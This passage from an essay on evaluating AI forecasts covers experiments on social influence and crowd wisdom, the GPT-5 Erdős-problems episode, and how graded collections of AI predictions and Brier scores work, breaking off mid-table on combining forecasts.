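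The two uses also differ in how they handle repetition. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being released this month, and someone posts a screenshot that is three times as likely to appear if the release is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. Then four other people repost the screenshot. A forecaster who traces all five posts to the same screenshot stays at 43%, while one who treats them as separate evidence multiplies the original odds by 3 five times and arrives at 98%.

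Checking a lead means finding the original source and its date, then reading the question's rules to see whether the fact would count. A company's own benchmark score, for example, may not settle a question that relies on an independent test. It also helps to check whether the market or crowd forecast has already moved, because adjusting it for the same news would count that news twice. Leads tend to overrepresent successes, since people share a surprising success more readily than a dull failure. A forecaster who finds three posts about tasks a new model can do should also look for tasks it failed.

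## Experiments on attention and social influence

Reposts of one screenshot are easy to recognize as copies, but borrowed opinions are harder to spot when people put them in their own words. Readers may have liked a popular post because it was right or because others already liked it. Experimenters can separate these explanations by randomizing what each person sees.

### Songs in eight separate worlds

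Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided everyone else among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These people also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so the eight worlds began under the same conditions and developed separately.

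In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than in the group that chose without seeing the counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the page listed songs by popularity. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

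The counts changed which songs people downloaded much more than how many they downloaded. In the first experiment, people who saw counts downloaded 1.2 songs on average, and those who didn't downloaded 1.1. Songs averaged only about 17 downloads each per world, so a few early visitors could easily put a song ahead.

A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 people a reversed popularity ranking of songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last for the market as a whole.

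Anyone who measures enthusiasm for an AI model on social media can't tell how the discussion would have gone with different early posts. The experiments with songs show that popularity is a poor measure of what people would have chosen alone. Songs have no correct answer, so other experiments are needed to test whether social influence also makes estimates less accurate.

### One planted vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how much a single vote matters on a news site similar to Reddit. For five months they randomly assigned comments an initial up-vote, down-vote or no vote. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the experiment covered 101,281 comments. A planted up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average.

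Planted down-votes had little lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from people who thought the comment deserved better. Early up-votes therefore inflate a comment's score, whereas other readers tend to correct for early down-votes.

The planted votes could have worked by changing people's opinions or by drawing in a different set of voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could distinguish the two because it had followed the same users over time. The planted votes brought in more voters, but there was little sign that these voters were more positive to begin with. Within some groups of users, the proportion of up-votes changed, so the planted votes worked at least partly by changing opinions.

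Site design can add to the advantage. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes how social media sites rank well-rated items higher, where more people see them and can vote for them. This is a problem for researchers who use votes to find good posts. Boss and colleagues weighted some of their Reddit series by votes, and Ye and colleagues dropped posts with a score below 5. Both methods treat each vote as an independent judgment, although some of the votes were reactions to earlier votes.

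Herding may be weaker in some discussions of AI. Muchnik and colleagues found it in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of IT, economics, general news or entertainment. A post about a benchmark probably belongs under IT, while one about an AI company's revenue or the risks of AI is closer to business or politics.

### Estimates that converge without improving

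In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions with correct answers, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for being close. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing, depending on the question. They sat in separate cubicles and could not talk, so they had no reason to agree with others except to get a better answer.

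The results are easiest to understand through an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Suppose two people forecast benchmark scores of 50% and 90%, and the actual score is 80%. Their squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500. The mean forecast is 70%, with a squared error of 100, and the diversity is 400. The two people then see each other's forecasts and move to 65% and 75%. Their average squared error falls to 125 and the diversity to 25, but the mean forecast is still 70%, with a squared error of 100. Each person is now closer to the actual score, although it no longer falls between their two forecasts.

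An experiment with students in Zurich had a similar result. Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates much less diverse without significantly reducing the error of the group's combined answer. The correct answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side to bracket it than in groups that didn't see others' answers. The students also became more confident.

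Lorenz and colleagues combined answers with the geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, because a few huge guesses distorted the ordinary average. For the murder question, the first answers had an ordinary average of 838 and a geometric mean of 174, while the true number was 198. Although participants were paid, a few typed in absurdly large numbers for fun, and the researchers removed them.

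Other researchers doubted the conclusion. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the result surprising, because in earlier research people who received statistics or arguments from others became more accurate. The experiment was also small, with only 24 group results for each kind of feedback, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

### Evenly connected groups and hubs

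Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports a larger experiment, run with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, that did find an improvement. The 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. Most were in networks of 40 people. They answered alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In 13 networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in another 13 one randomly chosen person, the hub, had far more than anyone else. A control group of 320 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

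In the evenly connected networks, the spread of answers fell 43%, much as it had in Zurich. But the error of the group's median also fell 12%, and that of its mean 10%. Neither error changed significantly in the control group, so a second chance to think does not explain the gain.

Becker explains it with a simple model in which people revise their estimates by averaging:

new estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average estimate of connections

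The weight a measures how firmly someone sticks to an estimate. Suppose the truth is 80, one person says 70 with a = 0.8, and another says 30 with a = 0.4. They revise to 62 and 54, which moves their mean from 50 to 58. If both had the same a, the mean would stay at 50. A group's mean therefore improves when the more accurate people are more stubborn. In the experiment, people with larger initial errors were less stubborn, revising more even after the researchers accounted for how far each person's answer was from the answers they saw.

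Networks with a hub didn't reliably become more accurate. The group's answer moved toward the hub's first answer, and the correlation between the two was 0.92. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the hub's answer pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. The hubs were participants chosen at random, whereas people on social media become hubs by attracting followers. On StockTwits, users with more followers were less likely to be skilled.

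Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect gains of this size. The kind of question may also help explain the mixed results. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people, including these two. Concentrated influence tended to help when the first estimates included a few enormous ones, and to hurt when they were spread evenly around the middle. A few wild guesses can make a group's average far too high, but a randomly chosen hub is unlikely to have made one of them.

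Forecasts of AI revenue can include a few enormous values, but benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a dominant forecaster is more likely to make a group's forecasts worse on benchmarks than on revenue. Even for revenue, taking the median is a simpler way to limit the effect of extreme guesses than relying on one dominant forecaster.

### Answering before looking

Everyone in the Zurich and network experiments gave an answer before seeing anyone else's, but people on social media usually read before they post. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* tests the effect of seeing others' choices first. People took turns choosing between two answers, and some could see how many earlier participants had picked each. Those who saw the counts were individually more accurate, but their majority was wrong more often. In a larger online experiment, long sequences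 of people eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities persisted on hard ones.

A simple calculation shows how individuals can improve while the majority gets worse. Suppose each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. If 101 people answer without seeing one another's choices, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. Now suppose they answer in turn, weigh each earlier answer as heavily as their own evidence, and trust their own evidence if there is a tie. As soon as one answer is two ahead, everyone afterward picks it regardless of their own evidence. The wrong answer gets there first with probability:

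0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 = 31%

Copying makes each later person right about 69% of the time instead of 60%, so it is sensible for the individual. But it raises the majority's risk of being wrong from 2% to 31%, because nearly all the private evidence goes unused.

Financial forecasters do the same thing outside the laboratory. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang studied Estimize, a website where professionals, amateurs and students forecast companies' earnings. The more public information users viewed before forecasting, the less weight they gave to what they knew themselves. Their own forecasts improved, but the site's average forecast got worse. Users who look at more information may differ in other ways, so Da and Huang also worked with the site to restrict what users could see for randomly selected stocks. Independent forecasts again produced a better average,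 and Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015. Even when the forecasts were visible, the site's average beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time, according to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019).

| Study | Did people answer alone first? | Effect on individuals | Effect on the group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Yes | More accurate, in a later reanalysis | No significant change |
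| Becker, evenly connected networks | Yes | More accurate | More accurate |
| *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* | No | More accurate | Majority wrong more often |
| Da and Huang | Often not | More accurate | Less accurate |

Whether people answered alone first explains most of the disagreement between the studies. Sharing answers can help, or at least do little harm, if people commit to their own before seeing others' and nobody has much more influence than the rest. It does harm when people see others' answers first, because the group may never learn what they knew. Forecasting platforms can ensure that people answer alone first by hiding the crowd's forecast until they enter their own. Social media sites meet neither condition, because people read before they post and a few accounts reach most of the readers.

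A count of posts therefore overstates the amount of independent opinion. Copying raises r, the correlation between people's errors in the variance formula. At r = 0.6, averaging even a million posts reduces error variance less than averaging two independent forecasts.

### Influencers and citations

Social media affects which papers researchers find, so it can also affect which ones they cite. This matters to an analyst who distrusts likes and uses citations instead because researchers presumably cite papers they have found useful. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied more than 8,000 machine-learning papers that two popular X accounts shared between December 2018 and October 2023. The accounts, run by Aran Komatsuzaki and a user known as AK, mostly post about new papers by other people.

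The researchers matched each shared paper with one that the accounts had not shared. The papers in each pair came from the same year and the same conference or journal, covered similar topics, and had similar numbers of authors with similar citation records.

| Account | Median citations of shared papers | Median citations of matched papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Komatsuzaki | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |

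The paper's abstract rounds these ratios to two to three times. One possible explanation is that the two accounts pick better papers. To check, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference reviewers' scores for 939 of the pairs and found no significant difference. They also used review scores to adjust for quality that the matching had missed, which reduced the estimated effect of sharing but did not remove it.

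This is good evidence that sharing raises citations, though not proof. Reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of quality, and someone good at picking useful papers could spot merits that reviewers missed. A randomized trial would settle the question, and Weissburg and colleagues cite two such trials in other fields that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. Machine-learning researchers rely on X much more than researchers in those fields, so sharing may have a larger effect in machine learning.

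If sharing a paper on X raises its citations, an analyst can't treat those citations as confirmation of its popularity there, because the same post may have caused both. Counting both as evidence that the paper is important would risk counting the same signal twice. AK and Komatsuzaki aren't independent judges either, since AK had also posted 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared.

Citations can also distort an analyst's view of where progress is happening. Both accounts consistently favored papers from American institutions while China's share of AI papers was rising, although many of the authors' affiliations were unknown.

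### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, posts on X claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved ten open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. The problems came from a website where another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists more than a thousand of Erdős's problems. On the site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a published solution.

The first account, from Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, was accurate. He praised GPT-5's skill at searching the literature after it discovered that someone had solved one of the "open" problems about 20 years earlier. A few days later, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then wrote that it had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Sellke's wording was correct but easy to misread without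 Bubeck's earlier explanation. Weil left out the words "listed as", which made the claim false.

Bloom soon called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. Critics, including the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and their comments spread widely too.

A surge of excited posts was followed by a surge of mocking ones. Both were reactions to the same ten literature searches, which were weak evidence about whether AI would soon prove new theorems, because a model could have found those papers whether it was close to doing so or years away. The searches did show that GPT-5 could find obscure results, which is useful to mathematicians.

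Todd's review of forecasts records that AI went on to solve major open problems in 2026, including Navier–Stokes. Weil's false post and its debunking were both poor evidence about this trend. Someone who became more optimistic because of the post would have been right about the trend for a bad reason, while someone who took the correction as a sign that AI was far from solving open problems would have been wrong.

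### Checking a wave of posts

An analyst can start by removing reposts and counting each account once. If 1,000 posts say a new model has solved a famous problem, but 700 are reposts and the other 300 come from 240 accounts, there are at most 240 separate opinions. Reposts should stay in the count only if the question is about attention, such as how many people will hear of a model.

The next step is to trace each remaining post to its original source. Many people paraphrase a claim without linking to it, but unusual wording, the same rounded number or a shared mistake can reveal the copying. If 230 of the 240 accounts rely on the company's announcement and ten rely on a mathematician who checked the proof, the analyst has two pieces of evidence. The mathematician's check deserves more weight than the announcement, however few people shared it. In the Erdős case, tracing the claim back would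 have led to Sellke's more careful wording and then to Bloom's definition of "open".

Analysts can also compare forecasts posted before and after the most widely shared post. If forecasts ranged from 40% to 90% beforehand and cluster around that post's figure of 70% afterward, the analyst should check whether new evidence, such as a test result, came out in between. If none did, people probably copied the figure, and their agreement is no reason to be more confident in it. The early range is then a better guide to how uncertain people were.

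The first people to post about a model are often its fans or its developer's staff. They may have read one another's posts on other sites, and they write before anyone has had time to check the claims. In the Erdős case, the early posts spread the mistake, and an analyst who read only those would have missed the correction in later posts.

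## Graded collections of public predictions about AI

Most public predictions about AI go unchecked, but a few people have collected some, waited for their dates to pass and marked each one right or wrong. These collections show in detail how particular predictions failed, but they are a poor guide to how well anyone forecasts in general. The results can change with any of the compiler's decisions about which predictions to include, what each one meant, when it was due, who grades it and how much credit a near miss gets.

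### Which predictions get in

Every year on the forum LessWrong, jessicata collects AI predictions and evaluates those that have come due. Of the 11 evaluated claims in the list for 2025, one was right, one was partly right and nine were wrong. Gary Marcus was right that no single AI system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year. Jack Gallagher predicted that most people would stop using Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, and was partly right because a rival method became popular. The X user @chatgpt21 expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the best model reached 37.2%. Another user, @kimmonismus, thought that with six more months of improvement the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs.

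Eight of the nine wrong predictions overestimated AI, while the ninth, jessicata's own from 2023, underestimated it. The list is a convenience sample, and jessicata warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect AI to be impressive soon.

That bias is probably stronger in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which aims to log the "loudest" predictions. In September 2026 it listed 11 claims, of which five had been settled, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim about radiologists, Dario Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Musk's and Amodei's claims are also on jessicata's list, so the two collections are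 not independent evidence.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has a better inclusion rule because each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades all of them. Its publisher, Air Street Capital, invests in AI companies and so has an interest in looking well informed, but it can't quietly leave out a prediction it has already printed. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of the 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as hits.

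| Collection | How predictions get in | Settled | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jessicata, for 2025 | One person's choice of public statements | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The loudest claims | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| State of AI Report | Every forecast in its own annual report | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 |

The three collections cover mostly different questions and years, so the comparison is indirect. But the inclusion rules alone could explain much of the gap.

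A list of bold deadlines especially penalizes people who expect fast progress. Suppose one person says AI will reach a milestone in two years, another says 20, and it takes three. The first person is wrong by one year and the second by 17. But the first is marked wrong after two years, while the second may never be, because "about 20 years" is neither bold nor precise enough to be listed. This is how company leaders can look like terrible forecasters in such a list and only slightly too optimistic in Todd's comparison of how fast different groups expected AI to advance.

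The date of logging also matters because someone who picks predictions with hindsight can produce almost any hit rate, even if every one is graded fairly. The ledger's history for Hinton's claim begins in June 2026, five years after the deadline. The other four settled claims were due in 2025, so they were probably also added after the outcome was known. Removing a pending claim doesn't change the score that day, but it can change later ones. The August issue of the AI Forecast Ledger had a twelfth claim, that AI agents would earn revenue, which was still pending but had been removed by September.

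### What the claim meant and when it was due

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When jessicata marked this as false "in the relevant sense", a commenter asked whether he had meant lines of code, which would be a natural reading. Jessicata replied that anyone can write a script that produces endless lines, and that code merged at big technology companies would be a better measure. The commenter thought Amodei was probably wrong anyway. Nobody had fixed a measure before the deadline, so the grader had to choose one afterward.

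The ledger's treatment of Hinton shows how a grading rule can test something different from the original statement. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The ledger counts this as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and marks it wrong because their number in the United States rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is good evidence against his advice on training, but weak evidence on whether AI could read scans better than radiologists, since hospitals can hire more of them for many reasons. The claim may well fail on both readings, but each should be graded separately.

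Some predictions need rewriting before anyone can grade them. Anthropic expects "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. One commenter on jessicata's list took this to mean that AI will do tasks that occupy a Nobel laureate for hours, days or perhaps weeks, which is a much weaker claim than that it will make discoveries that take years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to restate the prediction so that events could prove it true or false. The writer gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything but wishes it had been more precise.

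Scoring forecasts strictly by their deadlines also gives near misses the same mark as wild ones. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. The forecast was wrong, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than nine months after the deadline. On a simple list, McLau's forecast gets the same mark as the one about half of all white-collar jobs.

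The State of AI Report's misses are often predictions that came too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model was also too early. The publishers accept these as misses because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is the right rule for scoring, but a second column could show how late each event was, which would help readers learn from the record.

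### Who grades, and what a partial hit is worth

Of the State of AI Report's 69 graded forecasts, 33 were right and 13 were partly right. Its score is 48% if partial hits get no credit, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they get full credit. The choice matters most for the 2025 forecasts, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Their score is 20%, 45% or 70% under the same three rules.

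One of those five predicted a backlash against data centers in the United States. Opposition became a campaign issue, but the forecast also predicted an effect on the 2026 elections, so the State of AI Report gave it partial credit. Splitting the forecast into two questions would have made the grading less subjective.

The publishers grade their own work and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. They print a reason for every verdict and say they never edit a prediction or quietly revise a grade. If partial hits count as half, their 2018 to 2024 forecasts did best on what companies would build and adopt, at 75%, and worst on geopolitics and investment, both at 38%. The low score on investment is some reassurance about the grading, because the forecasts come from an investor. But each 38% comes from only four forecasts, so changing one miss to a hit would raise it to 63%.

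AI models now commonly grade predictions. The ledger uses DeepSeek V4 and Grok to check verdicts blind, though Grok comes from one of Musk's companies and the ledger also grades Musk. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt, who had graded his 2024 forecasts himself, asked three AI assistants to grade his forecasts for 2025. His prompt called them "the AI predictions I made", which revealed that the grades would please or disappoint the person asking. The prompt also didn't define what a grade meant. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to a prediction that Google would strengthen its lead in AI video and also lead in building simulated worlds. That 8 could mean that the prediction was mostly right or that only one of its two parts was right.

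### Grading a scenario by its pace

Grading a forecast by how far ahead or behind it is avoids marking it simply right or wrong, but it requires new choices. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027 in February 2026, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with their scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had a company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, so a simple calculation puts the pace at about a third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, though, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

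Their overall figure of roughly 65% depends on how they combined such results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly preferred the categories, so that computing power wouldn't dominate. But Metaculus warns that once the results are in, people can usually find a scoring method that supports the answer they prefer. An error in a 2025 graph also affected the comparison. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could do was 1.04 times as fast as in the trajectory the authors' model produced, but 0.66 times as fast as in the one they had mistakenly published.

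Another reviewer had been more generous the previous autumn. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put progress about one month behind them. The scenario came out in early April, so reaching its August milestones at the end of September means that five months of predicted progress took six, or about 83% of the predicted pace.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its authors' dates for an "automated coder" earlier because AI coding had improved faster than they expected. The update defines an automated coder as AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) regraded the scenario in August.

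| 2026 | Pace compared with AI 2027 | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder | Lifland's median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 65% | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | About 65% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | 70–90% | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Part of the rise in pace came from a change in which predictions were graded. In August the graders dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks. One of these was that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85%, but the best model reached only 74.5%. AI progress also sped up, and the published ranges don't separate the two effects.

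Changing a starting estimate can lower a grade, too. The authors had assumed that AI was already speeding up software research noticeably in early 2025. They lowered that estimate after a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed programmers down, and now think AI reached the assumed starting level only at the end of 2025. One of them wrote in a comment for the AI Futures Project (2026) that this arguably makes the scenario's grade too harsh, because a year of real progress barely counts.

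A single figure for the pace of progress also hides predicted events that have not happened. In the scenario, by mid-2026 the Chinese government is merging the country's AI projects, and the leading American company is secure against professional criminal hackers. In August, the authors saw no sign of the merger and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet that secure.

In November the assessment partly reversed. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. A grade given partway through a forecast period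 is itself partly a forecast, and this one changed a lot in nine months.

### Hit rates and lucky guesses

A hit rate means little unless we know how likely the events were. Suppose a well-informed person would have given each of the State of AI Report's 69 forecasts a 30% chance. About 21 would be expected to come true, and if the forecasts were independent, the chance of 33 or more hits would be less than 1 in 500. If each had a 50% chance, 33 hits would be an ordinary result. The publishers say that most of their forecasts were about unlikely events, but they didn't publish probabilities, so readers can't tell which case is closer. Marcus correctly predicted that AI would *not* do something within a year, but predicting "No" every time can produce a high hit rate, as it can on Polymarket.

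The ledger's only hit is recorded as a prediction by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The prediction came from a disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano, who set out both positions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%, so the hit was actually a forecast that the event probably wouldn't happen. Its Brier score is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano's forecast and 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

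Christiano also calculated that, if people had trusted the two equally, a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, because Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Without a gold medal, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by a factor of only 0.92/0.84 = 1.1. He later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to update less. Yudkowsky's forecast wasn't unusually high. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and another had just bet a new play-money market on the question down from 58% to 40%.

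When enough people make predictions, at least one is almost certain to be right by chance. If 100 people each predict a different event that has a 5% chance, and the events are independent, at least one prediction will come true 99.4% of the time. People then hear about the correct predictions and forget the others. Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI in mathematics looks prescient, but jessicata's list includes similar predictions from other people. McLau had been more specific, and the user @alz_zyd_ expected AI to dominate human mathematicians within five years. To judge Schmidt's skill, we would need his other predictions, including the forgotten ones.

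### Cotra's ten probabilities

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 are easier to evaluate because she stated probabilities in January. For each of five subjects, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed all ten predictions as of 13 August.

| Subject | 80% task | August | 20% task | August |
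|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make a long game as good as one of her favorites | Not yet |
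| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

On each task, Cotra will get a Brier score of 0.04 if the outcome she thought more likely occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, for an average of around 0.16 if her probabilities are right. The verdicts on the party, the four-minute video and the paper were in serious doubt in August. If all three match her predictions and the other seven verdicts don't change, her average will be 0.04, which is excellent. Each of the three that goes against her will add 0.06, so her average could rise to 0.22, barely better than saying 50% every time.

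Scoring only the two clear successes would give 0.04, but that would be misleading because a task can be counted as a success in May but not as a failure until 31 December.

The doubtful cases show why outcomes need clear rules. AI had solved more than a dozen open problems in mathematics, and Cotra first thought the paper prediction had clearly come true. People on X objected that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper, so she called the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". She also delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable at first marked the video task as done, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. The Slay the Spire standard also changed from a top player in January to a top player with 50 hours of practice in August, though the change didn't affect the verdict this time.

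Planned Obsolescence records that in January the best model scored 154 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and that the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Simple extrapolation gives 169.5, and Cotra forecast 169. If she is right, she will deserve credit for sensibly following a trend that continued. Her median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion a year by December. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that put Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at over $40 billion in July. Her median will probably be too low again, though the total may still fall below her 80th percentile of $300 billion.

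### Turning someone's posts into a record

Anyone who wants to know how far to trust a person's posts about AI can build a small curated record of that person's predictions. It is safest to log every checkable claim from a chosen starting date, before its outcome is known, and to keep a copy of the post. Old posts can help if the logger takes every claim from a fixed period, including the dull ones, but deleted posts will be missing. Twenty posts repeating "AGI by 2027" count as one claim, but if the person changes the date, that is a new forecast, and the old one stays in the record. Commenters on jessicata's list have suggested automating this with an account that people tag under a prediction, or with a program that collects the claims of about 100 AI influencers.

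Each claim then needs a measure, a threshold, a deadline and a source that will settle it. Amodei's claim could become "AI wrote at least 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic in September 2025, according to the company". The person who rewrites the claims shouldn't know the outcomes. Claims too vague to rewrite belong on a separate list, and if that list is much longer than the main one, the record covers few of the forecaster's claims.

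Few posts give a probability, so the logger needs a fixed rule for converting words into numbers. The values below are only an example.

| Wording | Probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated figure, such as McLau's 60% | As stated | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| "Near guaranteed" | 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| A plain "will" | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| "Probably" or "likely" | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
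| "More likely than not" | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "Wouldn't be surprised" | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Under this rule, Musk's prediction that AI would "probably" be smarter than any human scores 0.49, a smaller penalty than "will" would have received. People use these words differently, so it helps to repeat the calculation with other probabilities. If two people swap places in the ranking when "will" is taken to mean 80%, the record isn't enough to rank them.

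At least two people who did not choose the claims should grade them without seeing who made them. A third can settle disagreements. If a verdict is still unclear, the record should give the score with the claim counted as right and with it counted as wrong. AI models can search for evidence, but a person has to check what they find. As with Cotra's tasks, graders should wait for the deadline even when a claim comes true early.

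The last step is to compare each forecast with the one trend extrapolation gave on the day of the post. Suppose the trend points to a benchmark score of 60% in a year, and similar extrapolations have typically missed by ten points. If those misses are normally distributed, a score of 70% or more has about a 16% chance. If the score reaches 70%, someone who said it "will" gets a penalty of 0.01, compared with 0.71 for the trend forecast, and so gains 0.70. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.03, and the person loses 0.78. Someone who repeats the trend forecast neither gains nor loses in either case.

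The tournament studies suggest that separating skill from luck takes about 100 questions, and few people post that many checkable claims in a year. A consistent lean shows up sooner. If a person expected too much of AI in nine of their ten wrong claims, and the claims were about separate events, chance alone would produce a lean that strong in either direction only about 2% of the time. A reader could then start discounting that person's predicted dates long before knowing whether they are a good forecaster.

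## Combining the sources for a question about AI

Superforecasters, AI experts and open crowds often disagree about the probability of an event in AI, and people on social media often sound surer than any of them. Several groups have published ways of combining such forecasts, but few have checked their weights against outcomes, and hardly any have done so on AI questions.

### Weights that people have used

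In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of when AGI or transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Eight staff members judged how likely each source was to be well calibrated on this question, and Epoch averaged their answers to set each source's weight.

| Source | Average weight | Range among staff | Source's median date |
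|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a small group of proven forecasters | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 | 2059 |

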